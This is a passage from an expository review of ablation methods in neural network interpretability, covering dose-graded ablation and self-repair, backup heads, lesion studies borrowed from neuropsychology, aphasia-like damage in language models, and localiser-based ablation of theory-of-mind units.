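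Ahmad and colleagues did the equivalent in four language models. They gave each model pairs of short statements that differed in one detail, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy", and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, on which much of the verdict depended. When they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the paired statement, the model lost between 53% and 57% of its preference for the right answer.

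They then varied the core's activation in steps, which they call doses. If v is the value the experimenter gives a neuron, the dose is

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the second activation minus the first, where the first belongs to the statement the model is judging. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Then m = 5 and Δ = 4 − 6 = −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives

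λ(0) = 2(5 − 0)/(−2) = −5

| Value given to the neuron | Dose | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | the intact model |
| 5 | 0 | no information about which of the two statements it is |
| 4 | −1 | full reversal, the value for the false statement |
| 0 | −5 | far beyond full reversal |

Lower values of this neuron go with false statements, so setting it to zero acts as an exaggerated "false". When the model judges the false statement instead, Δ becomes +2 and zeroing gives a dose of +5, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to delete.

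Mean ablation does better on average, because the mean over a balanced set of statements lies near the midpoint. It can still produce a large dose when a neuron's two activations are close together. If they are 5.6 and 5.4 and the overall mean is 5, the dose is again −5. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses of magnitude up to 5.1. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which statement the new activation comes from, so about half the time it hardly changes the activation.

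For each later unit (a neuron, or a direction in the output of a head or feed-forward block), Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution to the right verdict at each dose. They did this by giving the unit the activation it would have on the paired statement at the same dose and recording how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

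E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. For one neuron in Mistral, own is about −0.39 and γ is about −0.40. In the intact model, at a dose of +1, this neuron lowers the right verdict by 0.79 logits. At a dose of 0 it lowers it by 0.39, and at −1 it has almost no effect. Ablating the core to dose 0 therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, which someone might call repair even though the neuron follows the same rule at every dose.

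They tested 81 later units, chosen because their weights make words to do with truth and falsehood more or less likely. They fitted each line to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then repeated the experiment at +½ and −½ to see whether the lines predicted the new results. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in the new results that the lines explained.

| Model | Neurons in the core | Units with a reliable slope | Variation explained at new doses |
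|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 18 of 20 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 17 of 22 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 14 of 16 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 19 of 23 | 0.65 |

Of the 81 units, 68 passed (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the law, which slightly overstates the result, because a unit passed if its slope differed reliably from zero, even if its response was far from linear. The predictions at the new doses are better evidence. Their median error was 9% of the unit's range, so a typical unit is unlikely to have stayed unchanged at small doses and then responded abruptly at larger ones.

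The new doses lay between the old ones, though, so many smooth curves would have predicted the responses to them. A simple curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. This matters little for the main argument, which only requires the response to be gradual. The more important limitation is that the responses level off beyond a dose of −1. Zeroing the neuron in the example above is a dose of −5, so the law explains why zeroing is a poor way to delete the signal but can't predict how the later units will respond.

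The study also covers only one task, reads the answer at a single token, and didn't choose its units at random, so there is little reason to expect the same ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out parts that contribute almost nothing until an ablation activates them. Such a part would be a true backup, like the emergency light.

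### Are there true backups as well?

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that parts of an intact model oppose one another. It compared what neighbouring layers write into the residual stream during ordinary use. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, and it undid more when the earlier contribution was stronger. But the pattern was not found in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in that model.

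In GPT-2 Small, at least one attention head helps compensate for ablations. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes this head, 10.7, which lowers a word's score if earlier layers already predict the word and it has appeared in the text. If researchers ablate the part that was predicting the word, head 10.7 stops lowering its score, which offsets some of the loss. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

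When Ahmad and colleagues applied graded doses to two of the name movers, seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law. All seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, and they list five of the other six as backups. They conclude that the backups were responding to the name movers all along.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same heads differently. Removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' extra contribution was supporting the answer. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing them separately.

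These results look as if backup components activate only when the name movers are removed, but a fixed rule could produce the same pattern. Suppose the name movers add 2 to the lead and a later head always adds 2 minus half of whatever the name movers add. In the intact model the later head adds 1, for a lead of 3. If the name movers are removed, the same rule makes the later head add 2, so the lead falls only to 2. Removing the later head instead also leaves a lead of 2. Each removal alone therefore lowers the lead by 1, but removing both lowers it by 3, which is one and a half times the sum of the separate losses.

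The two accounts are compatible for these GPT-2 heads, although "opposition" is a misleading word for parts that were already adding 0.57 to the right answer. The accounts would conflict over a fully dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that such a part can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Ahmad and colleagues' law doesn't cover such a part, and these heads aren't an example of one.

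Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into its sources for the same kind of sentence in a larger model, GPT-2 XL:

loss at the output = direct loss − weaker suppression − response of other parts − rescaling

Disabling ten heads that retrieve the right name led to a repair of 0.97 logits. Known suppressing heads contributed 0.32 of this, about a third, by subtracting less. All the other heads and feed-forward blocks contributed 0.51, and rescaling contributed the rest. The 0.51 is a net figure that may combine unidentified suppressors with true backups, so it doesn't show how much of self-repair Ahmad and colleagues have explained.

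The amount of repair also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the same data, in cases where an ablation caused a direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. An ablation that has no visible effect in a small model may therefore clearly reduce performance in a larger one.

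### Testing a part that seems idle

A tester who finds no effect should report the part's direct effect beside its total effect. Ablating either of two attention heads may lower a logit by 0.2, but if one head has a direct effect of 0.2 and the other 0.5, something is offsetting part of the loss of the second. Holding later parts at the outputs they had before the ablation, as Gong and colleagues did, can then show which of them compensate. The direct effect isn't enough by itself. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect but large total effects, since they affect the output through later layers.

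Measuring a component's direct effect on the output and removing it alone can both miss plain redundancy. If two identical circuits feed a later step that needs only one of them, neither has a direct effect on the output, and removing either changes nothing. The tester has to find both circuits and remove them together. Gong and colleagues search for such partners by measuring the damage from removing each remaining head, first in the intact model and then after removing the name movers. They look for heads whose removal does more damage the second time. Given a known backup and another head picked at random, their method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

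A joint removal needs the same controls as any other ablation. Gong and colleagues repeated their search after removing other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage. This time the search found the known backups no better than chance, which suggests that the backups were specific to the name movers.

Instead of ablating a part once, the tester should change its activation by several graded amounts that stay within its natural range. If another part's contribution changes steadily from the smallest amount, this suggests that the connection between them was already active. If the contribution stays flat and then jumps, this suggests a true backup. These graded changes are easy to arrange when every true statement has a false partner, but harder for coding, because a request for a program has no natural opposite. The tester could use pairs of requests that differ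 in one requirement, such as sorting a list in ascending or descending order, but this would test how the model handles that requirement, not its ability to code.

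## Why does a collapse after ablation not always reveal the capacity?

Removing a part can make a system's score collapse without telling us much about the capacity behind it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and disabled them one at a time. After each lesion, they checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

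| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

### Parts that everything needs

If Jonas and Kording had tested only Donkey Kong, they would have found between 1,560 and 1,946 transistors that the game couldn't start without. But all three games need at least 80% of these. In that respect, those transistors are like the console's power supply, which Donkey Kong also needs but which does nothing specific to that game.

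Language models have parts like this too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which disabling a handful of neurons reduced a model's output to repetitive noise. Those neurons would look essential to any ability researchers tested.

Tests of other abilities can show that an ablated part has a more general role, but only if they make similar demands. A computer with a weak power supply might run a simple game but crash on a demanding one. Researchers who ablate a coding region should therefore also test the model on another task that needs a long, exact answer, such as putting a list of dates into a fixed format. If the ablated model fails that too, it has probably lost something more general than coding.

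How specific a part seems also depends on which tests the researchers ran. Testing a fourth game could have shortened the list of transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong, but could not have lengthened it.

### States the model never met in training

A model may also fail because the ablation puts it in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, analysed this problem for a related method, in which researchers delete words from a model's input instead of parts from the model. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then measures how much a word matters by replacing it with a token that stands for a blank. The blank never appeared in that training, so BERT's answer to it depends largely on arbitrary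 factors such as its random initial weights. Those factors also affect the measured importance of "terrible", which is the gap between BERT's answer to "terrible" and its answer to the blank.

Hase and colleagues think people misread what happens when a word is deleted from a model's input. People take the result to show what the model learned from its data, when it partly reflects how the model happens to react to a kind of input it never learned about. This differs from the earlier criticism that one can't tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the failure. For a particular trained model, deleting the word plainly did cause the change. Ablations can be misread in the same way. If a model collapses when it loses a head, the loss certainly caused the collapse, but the head's normal job may explain only some of it.

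The effect can be large. When Hase and colleagues compared five ways of deleting the same words, BERT's accuracy on one sentiment test was up to 10.45 points lower when they replaced the words with zeros than when they used the blank token. They then trained models on both ordinary texts and copies missing 50% to 95% of their words. This raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between deletion methods, but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points.

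That solution works less well for internal parts. Training a model with random heads switched off would make their absence familiar, but it would also train the model to work without them, so researchers would be testing a different model. They can instead check whether the ability still collapses under a gentler method, such as optimal ablation or ablation at graded strengths.

### Selective damage without separate modules

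A part that only one test needs may still have no special connection to what the test is about. In the microprocessor experiment, removing any one of 186 transistors stopped one game but not the other two. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, which any program can use. Presumably the opening instructions of one game used a circuit that the other two didn't. Someone who knew nothing about processors might wrongly infer that the chip has a Donkey Kong module. Jonas and Kording suggest controlling what the processor is doing, for instance by having it repeat a single arithmetic operation, so that a failure would be evidence about the circuits for that operation.

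Even a double dissociation, in which each of two lesions impairs an ability that the other spares, does not prove that each ability has its own module. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, produced one between reading abstract words and reading concrete words, in a network with no module for either. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean", and they usually find abstract words such as "justice" harder than concrete ones such as "table". One known patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern. This contrast could be taken as evidence that the brain handles the two kinds of word in different places.

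Plaut and Shallice trained a small network to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, each represented as a set of features. A direct pathway ran from the letters to the features and produced a rough version of the meaning. A clean-up pathway ran from the features to another group of units and back, and moved the rough version towards a learned meaning. Concrete words had many more features than abstract ones, so the clean-up pathway had more information to use. During training, the network therefore learned to depend on the clean-up pathway for concrete words and relied more on the direct pathway for abstract ones.

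Damage to the network's direct pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, because the clean-up pathway could still repair many of the concrete words. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired the reading of concrete words more, because the network could read many abstract words without it. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that this pattern would count as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words under standard neuropsychological reasoning. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used such results to argue against that inference.

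Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is mostly about terminology. His earlier work with Nick Chater had concluded that a network without distinct parts can show only single dissociations, unless it is so small that individual neurons act as modules. Plaut and Shallice's network has two distinct pathways, and the lesions reveal them. But it would be a mistake to call one pathway "abstract" and the other "concrete" because of the words each lesion impaired most. Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model in which one lesion impairs arithmetic and another impairs coding.

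Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers make a thousand random lesions and report the two most lopsided results, they will probably have one that favours each ability. Choosing the lesions in advance and repeating each with fresh random samples guards against this. Chater has since concluded that double dissociation is not a generally reliable guide to how a mind is organised, and that each case needs support from other evidence.

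### Shortcuts fail cleanly too

The most serious difficulty is that shortcuts also depend on components, so an ablation can cause a collapse by disabling a shortcut rather than the capacity. BERT scored 77% on Niven and Kao's test of argument comprehension by using cues such as the word "not". Some of its parts must have registered these cues and used them to choose an answer. If researchers had found and disabled those parts, BERT would have been reduced to guessing. Its other abilities might well have survived, and a matched control ablation might have done little harm. The result would have looked like a selective loss of argument comprehension, even though BERT had never comprehended the arguments.

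Block's imaginary conversation machine would behave the same way. If someone deleted every stored conversation that mentions the weather, the machine could no longer answer questions about rain but would converse as well as before about everything else.

As with a right answer, the weight of a clean failure as evidence depends on a ratio:

P(clean failure | capacity) / P(clean failure | shortcut)

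There is no obvious reason to expect this ratio to be much above 1, and it could be below 1. A rule such as "choose the option with 'not' in it" needs little machinery and has little to do with the model's other abilities, so an ablation may be able to remove it without doing much other damage. Understanding an argument takes vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge, which the model also needs for other tasks, so an ablation that destroyed this understanding would probably do a lot of other damage. A clean failure does suggest that the score depended on particular parts of the model and not just on its general condition, but that would be true under either explanation.

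To tell a capacity from a shortcut, researchers can check whether one ablation impairs dissimilar tests of the same capacity. For argument comprehension, they could use multiple-choice questions to find which parts of the model to ablate, then ask the ablated model to spot the flaw in a paragraph or write the missing assumption. Cues in the wording of multiple-choice options would not help with either task.

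| Test used to find the parts | Dissimilar test of the same capacity | Tests of other abilities | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Passes | The two tests share machinery, perhaps for the capacity |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The parts serve only the first test, as a shortcut would |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The damage is general |

The intact model has to pass both tests of the capacity, because otherwise the ablated model's failure on the second can't be attributed to the ablation. The tests also have to differ in wording, format and subject, because the ablated parts might serve anything the tests have in common. If the ablated model passes the second test, the intact model may have been using a shortcut on the first, or it may have two real ways of doing the same thing. Kum and colleagues made a modest check of this kind by switching from other programming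 languages to Python, but the tests in every language required the model to write a program.

### Do damaged models develop aphasia?

Researchers who study aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, have tried to produce it in language models. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but usually understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If damage to a model produced the same types of aphasia, the model might divide language tasks among its parts somewhat as the brain does.

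*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* reports that damaging selected units in a language model produces symptoms like those of aphasia. The researchers trained copies of two models, OLMoE and the more conventional OLMo, on transcripts of people with different types of aphasia, and ranked units by how much they contributed to learning each type of speech. They then damaged the highest-ranked units for each type in the original models, up to 2% of all units. This lowered scores on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test marked out of 100, by more than random damage of the same size did. When the researchers asked OLMoE "How are you today?" after damaging the units linked to Broca's aphasia, it answered only "Yes".

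The fall in scores after the lesions is better evidence that the models were damaged than that the damage was human-like. The score combines speaking, understanding, repeating and naming, so a fall shows how severe a deficit is but not which type it is. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so even slight damage could have produced a diagnosis. The evidence that the two lesions caused different types of aphasia comes mainly from a few sample answers. OLMo's scores were similar after the two lesions, while the Wernicke lesion did more harm in OLMoE.

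In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (May 2026) examined the individual symptoms. They used five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer has seven large grids of weights, four for attention and three in the feed-forward block. Each lesion zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one grid. Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions and gave the damaged models 20 prompts covering writing a passage, repeating text and understanding words and sentences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked 112,426 outputs, some of them repeats, for 21 symptoms.

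Feed-forward damage caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, and attention damage in 56.8%. The mix of symptoms differed too. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, off-topic or repetitive answers and stock phrases, and attention damage to problems with fluency and the forms of words. Roll and colleagues measured the overall difference as

δ = √( Σ (fₛ − aₛ)² )

where fₛ and aₛ are the percentages of outputs that show symptom s after feed-forward and attention damage. The difference was 3.73 percentage points across all lesions and 8.05 when they zeroed a whole grid. It is reliable, and it recurred in all three families, but it is nowhere near a double dissociation. The biggest shift they list for a single symptom is 2.2 points.

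The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Several symptoms involving grammar and meaning were most common after damage to the first half of the layers, and several involving fluency peaked about 60% of the way through. Lesions more than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect. In a model with seven billion parameters, damage to any single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the difference between feed-forward and attention damage reappeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once.

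They compared the models with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcripts. Of these, 5,000 came from people with one of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Failure to find a word | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
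| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The model figures include some outputs from intact models. This lowers the figures, but not by enough to explain why word-finding failures were more than 70 times as common in the transcripts. Symptoms also combined differently in a smaller set of texts that speech therapists had labelled, where 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people and only 3 in models. Of the 306 human texts in that set, 50 fitted a classical type of aphasia, while none of the 255 model outputs did.

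The figure for repetition loops deserves less weight than the others because Roll and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that some undamaged models looped in this way, so its experiments penalised repetition. When Roll and colleagues discouraged repetition in a smaller test, feed-forward and attention damage still had different effects.

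Roll and colleagues also worried that zeroing weights creates states that never occurred in training, so they repeated the experiment with each weight set to an average value and got similar results. But weights in a trained model usually average close to zero, so this check may be weaker than it sounds. They sensibly describe their results as a stress test, not a map of what each part normally does.

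### Why the aphasia studies disagree

*Language Impairment as a Lens* looked for lesions that produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish normal speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a class for two milder types, and "model scrambles" (garbled output that no patient would produce). They asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella and ranked its attention heads by how much disabling each one made the story resemble the target type. They then disabled more and more heads until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%, and restored any they hadn't needed to disable. They did the same with instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

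The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and in the other 12 it produced scrambled answers. After losing 101 heads, Llama-2-13B-chat still answered that it knew Cinderella, but its version of the story was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers to the two tasks.

To check for a shortcut, the researchers then gave the damaged models the other task and five further writing prompts. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The classifier could detect aphasia in answers to new prompts. When the researchers left seven of the models intact and added a direction computed from patients' transcripts to the residual stream, it found the intended type in 67 of 153 such answers.

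The lesions still caused general damage on new prompts. The median number of correct answers to 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads. The search had apparently found ways to damage language in general that happened to look like a particular aphasia in one answer.

Picture naming provides better evidence of a real resemblance between damaged models and people with aphasia. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They had it name 175 pictures, in about 37 million attempts, and compared its responses with those of 88 people with aphasia. Six of the eight kinds of response, including correct answers and errors of meaning such as "dog"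 for "cat", tended to occur on the same pictures in the patients and the model, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.50.

The exceptions were real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat" (a correlation of 0.11), and invented words that don't sound like it (0.08). Yang and colleagues had predicted this, because LLaVA produces written tokens and has no stage at which it assembles sounds. Rarity is unlikely to explain the result, since patients made sound-alike errors more than twice as often as errors of meaning.

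But this resemblance is mostly in which pictures are hard to name. Leaving aside failures to respond, the patients' most common error on a picture never matched the model's. Stethoscopes and microscopes were among the hardest pictures for both, perhaps only because people talk about them less often than about cats. A damaged model and a damaged brain could share that difficulty without finding words in the same way.

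The studies therefore disagree more about what counts as resembling a patient than about what happens to damaged models. *Component-Level Lesioning* mainly used a total score, and Yang and colleagues compared the difficulty of individual pictures. *Language Impairment as a Lens* searched for damage that would give a particular result on one prompt, while Roll and colleagues damaged every layer in turn and counted the symptoms. A search through combinations of hundreds of heads can find a Broca-like answer even if such answers are very rare. When Roll and colleagues searched for lesions that resembled particular human types, they also found some.

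The survey by Roll and colleagues is the better guide to how these models usually break down, because nobody chose the lesions for how closely the damaged model resembled a patient. Its main weakness is that it used an AI model to identify symptoms. In *Language Impairment as a Lens*, a different AI judge matched at least one of two experts on only 55% of answers, and it recognised 23 of the 77 answers that the experts considered scrambles. Roll and colleagues had checked their scorer against experts. A second scoring model found the same broad difference between feed-forward and attention damage, but the results for individual symptoms depended on the scorer.

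Roll and colleagues conclude that the human types of aphasia depend on how people learn and process language, and are not what any damaged language system would show.

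## What happened when researchers ablated theory of mind in language models?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, and use this to predict what they will do. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task. In a version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave to children in the early 1980s, Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know about the move. None of the children aged three to four got this right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

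Researchers have used both benchmarks and ablations to test language models for theory of mind, and the two methods have had different problems.

### Passing and failing the false-belief task

Michal Kosinski gave language models stories like Maxi's and others about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but doesn't look inside, and the model has to say what she believes is in the bag. Kosinski also wrote versions in which Sam does look inside, so that a model couldn't pass by always repeating the label. His results suggested that theory of mind had emerged in language models. In 2023 Tomer Ullman found that models failed questions they had previously got right when he made small changes to such stories, such as making the bag transparent so that Sam can see the popcorn without opening it.

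Ullman's result suggested that the models had relied on surface patterns, but few studies of this kind covered many models or could rule out leaked test items. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tried to do both in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. They tested 17 open-weight models on 12 stories with 16 versions each. The main character sees somebody move an object in half the versions but not in the others. The question comes in two wordings, such as "John thinks the wine is in the..." and "John goes to get the wine from the...". The model's answer is whichever of the two places it gives the higher probability.

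The table shows the percentage of answers that OLMo 2 models got right before any fine-tuning. The training data for these models is public, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked that it did not include the stories.

| Model size (parameters) | Character missed the move, "goes to get" | Character missed the move, "thinks" | Character saw the move, "goes to get" | Character saw the move, "thinks" |
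|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

The largest model scored 98% on false-belief questions that used the word "thinks". People averaged 83% on the false-belief questions. But testing only false beliefs would miss an error the model made with the same wording: it usually named the old location even when the character had watched the move.

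The largest model's answers depend partly on whether the character saw the move, so it has not learned only to name the old place. A model that ignored what the character saw would give the same answers in both cases, and its two scores for a given wording would add up to about 100%. The smallest model's scores do, but the largest model's add up to 158% for "goes to get" and 133% for "thinks". The word "thinks" makes the largest model more likely to name the old place, whether or not the character saw the move.

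Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from ordinary usage. People tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when Bo may not have gone, and "Alex knows" when he did. To test this, they took the difference between a model's activations for the two wordings and added it to the model's activations while it answered "goes to get" questions. The model then got more false-belief questions right and more true-belief questions wrong, as expected if the wording were biasing its answers.

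Among the 17 models, larger ones did better on false-belief tasks but worse on true-belief tasks. Training to follow instructions reduced the effect of the wording, and further training for reasoning increased it. None of the 17 is a leading commercial model, so the results don't show how well the best systems of 2026 do. They do show that the open models are sensitive to what a character knows, though unreliably, and that they also use a shortcut.

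### Borrowing a method from brain imaging

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* notes that most work on this dispute has used behavioural tests, which don't reveal how a model reaches its answers. Several groups have tried to find out with localisers, which neuroscientists developed to identify specialised brain regions.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, began with the localiser for language. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all twelve words long, and recorded the residual stream as it left each layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, which makes 131,072 units. They ranked the units by

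t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are a unit's average activations for sentences and for made-up words, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. A high t means the unit responds more to sentences than to made-up words, by a margin that chance would rarely produce.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of units ranked by their localiser, the language of all ten models they ablated broke down. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still finished the sentence correctly when they zeroed as many random units. Zeroing 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The localiser had clearly found units that matter. But these results can't show that the damage was specific to language because,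 as the researchers acknowledge, a model without these units can't understand its input and so can't do any other task put to it in words.

For theory of mind, the researchers borrowed a localiser that contrasts ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories. In a false-photograph story, a photograph, map or sign shows how things used to be, such as a printed timetable that still gives a bus's old time. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an outdated description apart from the present facts, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about what somebody believes. Subtracting the response to the false-photograph stories from the response to the false-belief stories should therefore leave whatever is specific to thinking about minds. In people, these twenty stories are enough to identify a consistent set of brain regions.

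The results were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of units in ten language models and tested them on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories about people moving objects. Four of the ten models lost more accuracy than they did after random ablations.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, ranging from 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. They again zeroed 1% of the units and added two more theory-of-mind benchmarks, one with longer stories and one with conversations among several characters. They compared the effect of zeroing the selected units with that of zeroing random units, drawn 15 times for each model, and the units that the localiser ranked lowest. The models that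 accept images took only the mathematics tests, so the evidence on theory of mind comes from the 11 language models.

Zeroing the selected units did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did on any of the three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Jamaa and colleagues then selected units with a localiser for mathematics, which contrasts hard sums with easy ones. Zeroing these units lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units had.

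One possible reason is that the units were poorly chosen. Taking the top 1% always selects 1,311 units in a model like Llama 3 8B, even if none is related to minds, and with only ten stories in each condition, many units could rank highly by chance. The arithmetic localiser selects units that respond more to hard sums than to easy ones, and these may help with any difficult task, including following a long story about who saw what.

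The subtraction itself may also remove what the researchers want to find. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, identifies attention heads in the middle layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that track whether an earlier description still matches the world. These heads influenced the model's answer whether the description was a person's belief or a photograph. If other models work this way, the units that carry this information would respond about equally to both kinds of story, so their t values would be close to zero. The localiser would then miss the units used to solve false-belief tasks and select units that respond to something else about the stories, such as words for people.

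### Minds and hints

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used better localisers to test whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics. Pragmatics is the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony or a hint. In people, the two abilities rely on overlapping brain regions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues first tested 48 models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one group tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for quite different abilities often rank models similarly, because some models are better at nearly everything. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to account for this, and found that theory-of-mind scores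 predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. That makes general language skill a less likely explanation for the correlation, but general reasoning could still explain it.

For the ablations, the researchers used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new stories, 100 for each condition, modelled on material from brain-imaging studies. The stories covered false beliefs, communication, moral responsibility and economic games. The game stories have an especially close control. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The test question is about what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is about how much money he ends up with. Everything before the question is identical, so a unit can't rank highly just because one set of stories mentions more people.

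The researchers used these stories to build eight localisers, which they applied to 20 models. Each time, they zeroed at most 1% of the units, and only units whose response differed significantly between the two kinds of story. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the units whose response differed least. Before looking at the results, they predicted what they would find if theory of mind and pragmatics share machinery. The table gives the averages over all models and localisers.

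| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind scores fall | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Supported |
| They fall more than after the control ablation | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Supported |
| Pragmatics scores fall | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Supported |
| They fall more than after the control ablation | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Supported |
| General language scores don't fall | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | No reliable fall |
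| Pragmatics scores fall more than general language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | Not supported |

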